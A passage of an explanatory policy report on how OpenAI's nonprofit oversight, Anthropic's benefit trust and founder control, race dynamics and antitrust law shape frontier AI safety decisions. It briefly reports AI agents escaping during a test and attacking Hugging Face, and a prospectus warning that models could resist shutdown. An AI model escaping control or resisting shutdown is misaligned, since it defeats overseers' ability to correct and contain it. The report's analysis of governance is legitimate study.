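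The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under the agreement, OpenAI Group must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides the amount if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors are therefore partly responsible for not demanding them.

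### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They owe one duty to a charity and another to a company with outside investors, and if the Foundation wanted to replace the company's board, most of its directors would be voting on their own removal. OpenAI must train them every year to keep the two duties separate. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and to ensure that its mission and commercial success advance together. That aim is reasonable for most decisions, but on safety the agreement requires directors to ignore commercial success, which they may find difficult when they also discuss sales targets.

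California and Delaware both gave the OpenAI Foundation a year from the restructuring to have a second director who served only the Foundation. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests until 2021. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only the Foundation, which could mean that someone already on both boards should have left the company's board. But even the critics treat Christiano's appointment as sufficient, and under Delaware's summary the Foundation needs only two directors who are not on the company's board.

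Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

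In October the *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners who had complained to Bonta about the board in May, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move and listed directors' financial interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. The agreement requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets its board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement.

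The campaigners also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and dropped the last references to safety in the 2025 form. But the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The change in the tax form may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't alter the directors' legal duty. The campaigners' scorecard also states that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere it spreads those closures over roughly two years, and its source is a careers blog.

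Not For Private Gain makes a more specific complaint about OpenAI's written safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches critical capabilities in certain areas. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework without that commitment, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. California can fine the company for breaking the second framework, so the weaker policy has the clearer legal force. OpenAI did pause some of its work on Astra in August while moving it to more secure systems, and it promised to update the older framework. The directors' duty applies whatever the frameworks contain, and it could in principle fill the gap between them if a decision to continue developing such a model reached the board.

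### Musk v. OpenAI

Kolter and Taylor were testifying in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. He wanted the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

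A charitable trust arises when someone gives property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose. Musk argued that his money had come with such a condition. OpenAI replied that his donations carried no promise to remain a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit arm himself, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity, which had made the nonprofit far richer. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* put Brockman's stake at about $30 billion.

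The court did not rule on the substance of Musk's allegations. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes, a jury in Oakland found that he had missed the deadline for suing on each claim. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he could not sue over harm from before August 2021 on the first claim, August 2022 on the second or November 2021 on the third. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form covered only the time limits.

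Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, International Business Times still described that appeal as a promise. It reported an appeal under way in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Even if Musk appealed and won on the time limits, a court would still have to decide whether his donations created a trust and whether OpenAI breached it.

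That question matters for safety duties because it affects how binding a charitable promise is. If donations to an AI charity bind it to its original purpose, its founders can't later abandon that purpose to satisfy investors. Otherwise, the mission depends largely on the charity's directors and on whether an attorney general is willing to act.

The verdict concerned when Musk knew enough to sue, and neither attorney general was a party to the case. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved his other rights. In a request published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI's stock market listing, partly because of evidence that emerged in Musk's lawsuit. To get out of his promise, Bonta would probably have to show that OpenAI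 withheld something important in 2025. If he only thinks he should have asked for more, he has to work with the terms he accepted.

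## Anthropic's benefit trust and founder control after its stock market listing

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could make it accept a duty like the one in OpenAI's agreement. Its founders and their lawyers designed its safeguards themselves, giving a trust the power to choose most of the directors. When the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the founders also received a share that lets them outvote all other shareholders on most questions.

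### Why Anthropic added a trust in 2023

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it said that a business deal can harm people who never agreed to it, as when a factory pollutes. Customers and suppliers can bargain over such harms, but the general public can't. The company expected AI to have unusually large effects of this kind, including threats to humanity as a whole, and thought laws and social norms had not caught up.

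Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) let its directors protect the public, but it did not make them accountable to anyone who wanted them to do so. To fix this, Anthropic created a new kind of stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

The trust has places for five trustees, who must use its powers to ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' returns against its public purpose. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees have since elected their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust began with one of Anthropic's five board seats, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years.

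Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on rare decisions with extreme consequences. For example, it could make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market. The trust has to do this through the directors it picks, because it can't dismiss managers itself. Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

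Much depends on who the trustees are. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier says that choosing five people for this job was a gamble on their character. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is a global health leader, and in 2026 the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees need to recognise when the directors they chose are too easily satisfied by safety tests, though they don't need to run the tests themselves.

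### Who votes on what

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares belong mainly to business partners and generally have no votes. Mowshowitz names Google and Amazon among the Class N holders.

The other three classes carry power but no claim on profits. The trust's Class T share elects and removes a majority of the directors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* puts that majority at four out of seven. The co-founders' Class F share, held by a company called Founder LLC, always carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Employees who aren't co-founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. According to Mowshowitz, employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the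 ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If the founders can't form a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's ordinary shares at 1.6% of the total vote, so with the Class F share, the seven together control about 61%.

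The founders' special share lasts until about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

The trust has four of the seven board seats, but its majority is weaker for now because one of the four was probably still empty just before the listing. In October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust-elected directors and the fourth seat as vacant. Financial Express found the same three in the later prospectus, along with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

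Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If the trust needs someone else's consent to fill that seat, it can choose only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

| Who | Directors they can appoint or remove | Whom they can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Four of seven, with a complication over one seat | Nobody directly |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | The other three | Other shareholders on general matters; the trust, if all seven agree and a shareholder majority approves |
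| Employees (Class E) | None through these shares | Nobody alone, but they vote on certain special matters |
| Public investors (Class A) | None against the founders' wishes | Nobody, because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| Business partners (Class N) | None | Nobody |
| The board | Can dismiss the chief executive, but not the trustees | Managers |

### How the founders could remove the trust

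Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design, so the 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, explained that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fortune reported before the listing that Fried and Reiter considered the stockholders' power over the trust the key difference from OpenAI, because Anthropic's investors could terminate the body that was supposed to restrain them.

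The listing gave the founders more power over whether the trust can be dissolved. According to NPR, dissolving it now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. A single founder can therefore block dissolution even if every outside investor wants it. But if all seven agree, they need only a majority of the shareholder vote, whereas the old terms required a supermajority.

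The founders' power over the trust depends largely on whether their special share counts towards that majority. If it does, they can supply the majority themselves, and the only real obstacle is getting all seven to agree. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22% of the vote and need support from employees or outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If dissolving the trust is one of the special matters on which Class E votes, employees may also have a veto.

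loops reported that the trust agreement was not public in October and found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trust weak in practice, even if its drafters did not intend that.

Requiring all seven founders to agree is a stronger protection than requiring four, but the seven have rarely been on opposite sides. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that they left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. Two of them are brother and sister. One founder might well object to abolishing the trust, but might not hold out for long if the other six thought the company was in danger.

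### A dispute over two months of testing

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, and the directors chosen by the trust want two more months of safety tests. All seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, think the extra tests are unnecessary.

The trustees can't order a delay themselves, because the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Popular AI. It's also unclear whether Amodei must ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on this. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer, since Zico Kolter's committee can halt a release. If nobody brings the question to Anthropic's board, Amodei's decision stands and the model is released.

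If the board votes and the trust has filled all four of its seats, the trust's directors can win by four votes to three. PBC law lets them accept the lost sales. With one of those seats empty, the vote could be three to three, and the certificate in force in October let the chief executive break a tie. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei, as chief executive, would win. Razavi, who isn't a founder, could change the result by siding with the trust's directors.

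After a tie, the trust could try to fill its empty seat. It could also replace one of its own directors who had voted for an early release. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to block either move, because their special share has no vote on the trust's directors. The trust should win at this stage, unless the complication over one of its seats gives someone else a veto.

If Amodei ignored an order to wait, the board could dismiss him and appoint someone who would obey, so the trust's directors would again win as a matter of law. OpenAI's directors also had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and they still lost. Anthropic's directors would be dismissing one of seven founders who agreed with one another, and the other six and much of the staff might leave with him.

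The founders could also dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and they won a shareholder vote. They would then presumably use their special share to fill the trust's former seats. Arranging the vote could take much of the two months, so the tests might be nearly finished by then, but the trust would be gone before the next dispute. Trustees who understood this might give up the two months of testing to keep their power for a more serious dispute.

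Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described almost the same dispute to NPR, warning that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights" over a decision to hold a model back for a couple of months. He is right that this is possible, although one dissenting founder could block it. Even the threat of an alliance would weaken the trust, because the trustees would have to take it into account whenever they considered using their powers.

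No dispute between the trust and the founders is publicly known. Stavros Gadinis told NPR that agreement between them had helped delay the release of the company's Mythos model by several months, at a time when they felt they were ahead of their competitors. This is some evidence that they can hold back a model when they agree, but it doesn't show who would win if they disagreed.

### What Anthropic tells investors

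Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reported that the board may not resolve conflicts between shareholders and the public in shareholders' favour. The interests of the trust and the founders may also differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

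These warnings are useful to a board that wants to delay a model, because an investor who lost money would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden the risk. But they don't commit the board to anything. Directors could release the model on time without contradicting the warnings, and unlike OpenAI Group's directors, they could openly cite the sales a delay would lose as a reason to do so.

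The company also openly acknowledges the dangers of its technology. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found warnings that models could resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of before selling shares, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, so the length of the list isn't evidence of unusual caution. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

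On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, saying the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. As far as is publicly known, the founders made no such promise in the company's charter. But if California's suit against OpenAI succeeds, a public assurance like this could have legal consequences.

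### The cost of waiting

A two-month delay would be expensive mainly because Anthropic has already agreed to pay for so much computing. The Los Angeles Times put its commitments at roughly $500 billion, some lasting ten years, including $120.5 billion to a SpaceX subsidiary, $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion in an earlier draft of the prospectus, and Mowshowitz's figure is $800 billion. The totals depend on which agreements one includes, but Anthropic can't cancel most of these payments if a model is late.

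Anthropic could afford to wait. If it paid $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $8 billion during the two months, while models already on sale would bring in about $11 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would have other expenses too, but the listing added a record $81.3 billion to the $131 billion it already held, and a private share sale brought in another $26 billion, according to NPR.

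Losing customers is a more serious danger. The Los Angeles Times reported that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can stop spending at any time. If a rival released a better model during the delay, Anthropic might permanently lose some of that revenue, but it would still have to pay its computing bills for years.

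The listing also put a public price on the shares held by the people making these decisions. NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and that the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. Tallarita expects that price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, and expects investors to pressure the company as a result.

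According to The Straits Times, the founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, which leaves each of them with at least $4 billion. The promise probably weakens their personal motive to hurry. But a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high share price, and so does an employee whose Class E votes come from shares pledged to charity.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose do. Narasimhan holds 176,050 shares, Financial Express reported, and Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million worth in the offering. These two directors make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Their financial interests make them less independent than the trustees, though they don't prove that either director would put money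 first.

### What founder control protects against

Founder control makes the most sense when the founders and trustees both want a delay. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders who disliked a two-month delay could vote out the directors or sell the company to someone less patient. At Anthropic, shareholders can't do either without the founders' support. The company can also sell more shares to pay for computing without reducing the founders' share of the vote.

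In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have thought about the dangers of AI for longer than most investors, and they accepted a trust that can outvote them on the board. If one expects the main pressure on safety to come from the stock market, giving the founders more votes than public investors is a reasonable precaution.

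Founder control also protects founders from shareholders who want more caution, which weakens this defence. The Straits Times gave the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has voting control. For years, the company resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's public shareholders could be in the same position if the founders became less careful.

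The trust, the founders and the shareholders can each correct some of the others' mistakes. The trust can restrain founders who are in a hurry, but it fails if its trustees don't learn of a danger in time or are afraid to use their powers. The founders can resist market pressure to move quickly, but that protection disappears if they change their minds or come to believe a rival is about to overtake them. Shareholders might object to a gamble that could ruin the company, and a group with $2 million of stock can sue the directors. But shareholders can't outvote the founders, and they will often prefer an early launch.

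Competition can affect trustees, founders and shareholders at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its models to build better ones. If they believed this, all three groups could conclude, without any conflict of interest, that waiting two months was the more dangerous choice.

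## The case for changing the market developers compete in

If Anthropic's trustees, founders and shareholders all feared that a rival was about to overtake the company, giving any one of them more power would not lead to two more months of testing. Some people conclude that lawmakers have to change the market. They argue that a careful owner will give way when waiting means losing customers to a competitor. They also argue that careful rules will weaken if developers can raise money only by growing, because developers will comply as cheaply as they can and lobby against whatever slows them down. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections.

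Some people who hold this view think a handful of private companies have too much power, and want to break up some of that power or put it in public hands. Others would leave the companies as they are, provided that the same limits apply to all of them at once.

### How cloud companies steer developers they do not own

The AI Now Institute, a policy group critical of large technology companies, is among those who want less private power. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's survey of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society matters more than whether ChatGPT is useful. They think developers favour ever larger models partly because such models need computing power, data and staff that a few firms have. Start-ups can't grow or reach customers without those firms.

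Their June 2025 description of an industry without a consistent revenue stream no longer fits Anthropic. Their point about dependence has held up better. Anthropic has committed about $270 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, and Google and Amazon are also its shareholders.

A cloud company can influence a developer without controlling its board. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a paper from the British think tank Common Wealth, traces how Microsoft did this at OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and over the years it paid part of its investment in credit for its own cloud service. It got early access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer the company's research. According to the paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT after Microsoft pushed it to stop work on more advanced models and build a product from one it already had. In that case, commercial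 pressure sped up a launch but held back a more capable model, so it doesn't always push developers to build more capable models.

Other AI start-ups were in a similar position to OpenAI. Common Wealth calculated that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Some of that money returned to the three companies when the start-ups rented computing from them. New York and Illinois require large developers to list their main owners, but a supplier that holds no shares would not appear on the list, however much the developer owed it.

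### Which safety duties separation or public ownership would help

Structural separation would bar a company from owning both a cloud business and an AI developer. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Google DeepMind, and SpaceX could no longer train its own models while renting computing power to Anthropic.

Separating developers from their computing suppliers would mainly help regulators find out who is training large models. Duties under the three state laws depend on how much computing a developer uses in training, and the developer does the counting. When Google trains a model on its own machines, one company holds all the records. If the supplier were a separate company, a regulator could compare its count with the developer's. The supplier might be reluctant to report a customer that owed it $100 billion, but it would have less reason than the developer to hide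 a training run.

Separation would help less when a developer is deciding whether to delay a launch by three weeks. Microsoft influenced OpenAI through contracts and a minority stake, which a ban on outright ownership would leave in place. Google DeepMind would lose Alphabet's advertising revenue and have to look for investors who expect growth, so separation could increase the pressure on it. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that let developers postpone computing payments while they finished a legally required safety test.

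American courts are unlikely to order a separation soon. Brennan and colleagues took hope from the government's attempts to break up Google, but on 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make the company sell its advertising exchange. She instead imposed rules on its conduct, with six years of oversight by a monitor and a technical committee, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The judge in the separate case on Google's search business had also chosen conduct rules over a breakup. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its monopoly case against Meta in November 2025, five years after filing it. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, reported that many observers concluded that technology changes faster than antitrust cases move. A legislature could require separation by statute, but writing the reporting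 duty directly would be easier.

Public ownership could go further. Common Wealth wants a public research institution and wider access to the data that large companies hold, as an alternative to AI built for profit. The institution would be most useful for judging safety tests. If its engineers had trained capable models themselves, they could tell an inspector whether a developer had tested seriously or had chosen easy questions, and their jobs wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. The institution wouldn't have to match Anthropic's spending on computing to do this, although its experience would become less relevant the further it fell behind.

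If the state owned a frontier developer outright, it could order a delay without worrying about shareholders. But the same government would both own and inspect the developer, so a duty to wait might be harder for anyone outside the government to enforce. Officials who wanted a model for the armed forces could be as impatient as any investor, and private rivals and foreign governments would still be competing.

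### A model of the race

A formal argument for binding rivals together comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

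A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5. The follower then expects a value of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 (half of 0.8) if it lets the leader win, so it cuts its precautions and overtakes.

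If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would have to drop to 0.3 to win. Its expected payoff would be 0.3 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, complete enmity (e = 1) lowers the leader's safety level to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

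A law could require a safety level of at least 0.9 in the first case. If it binds only the leader, the follower can win with just under 0.6, so the law changes the winner but leaves the chance of disaster at about 40%. If it binds both teams, the follower can't lower its safety level enough to win, even if the leader chooses a safety level of 1. The simplest version of the argument for common rules is that a duty on one developer may achieve nothing unless its competitors share it, and that a shared duty gives the most careful developer room to do more than the law requires.

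Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it, because a follower who knows that the leader is only just ahead has more reason to take risks. A law that made developers publish their models' abilities could therefore unintentionally increase the danger.

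The model describes a single race in which only the winner can cause harm. Real developers sell to customers year after year, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, before anyone had won a race. A developer could also lose its customers after an accident, which would give it a selfish reason for caution. The percentages illustrate how competition can weaken precautions, but they don't measure how much it does in practice.

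### From an open letter to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

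Some of their employers agreed. OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast and added that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

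The heads of the companies wanted different oversight bodies, though. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals shortly before the letter appeared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

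*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for a deliberate slowdown. It said that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

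Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* listed its five parts:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
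- Developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei gives several reasons for binding every frontier developer. He wrote in September that Anthropic and others had suffered incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe, so he doesn't attribute the problem to one careless company. He also argues that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In November, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants a federal law that lets states go further in most areas and doesn't shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

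Amodei thinks competition can sometimes help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but accepts that a company does most to raise others' standards when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

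Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop instead of slowing down a little.

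The race model would predict the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days, since a company acting alone has less room for caution than one whose rivals must match it. But the gap would also be expected if the company supports strict rules mainly while they remain hypothetical. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity because the company is giving something up now. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI*, a newsletter post relaying a Reuters report (Parekh, 2026). Share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, but the rise is at least mild evidence against the view that investors punish every delay.

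### Who would gain from common rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it covers instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's earlier proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

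Some critics share Amodei's worry about competition but do not trust him to fix it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Gomez also has an interest, since Cohere competes with those companies.

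Whether the charge is fair depends on the part of the plan, and it fits audits and evaluators best. If they cost every developer $20 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4%.

Government power to block releases could be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Washington Examiner listed restrictions on open-source models first among its complaints. Willison quoted Anthropic's reply that it had never advocated a ban on publishing weights.

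The waiting period, by contrast, would shorten the leader's lead if a statute followed Anthropic's own 14-day version, which applies only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to stop using its best model for research while a company six months behind carried on as before. This makes it less likely that a company supporting the rule only wants to keep rivals out.

### How antitrust law limits safety agreements

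Rival developers can't simply agree to all this among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause in developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement of that kind.

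Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why the legal risk grows as a pause becomes more effective. A company that pauses alone is fairly safe because it has made no agreement, but its rivals can overtake it. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and trigger pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A formal pact with notification, verification and penalties for cheating would be the most likely to hold, but those features would also help prove an unlawful agreement.

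Safety may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward pauses that prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction. But before a company joined a pause, its lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

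On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly endorsed it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their objection to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The companies could answer that they publicly supported a policy and made no promises to one another.

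Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that requests for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off all his alarm bells, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

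Nobody has granted an exemption, but officials have left some room for cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but warns that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000.

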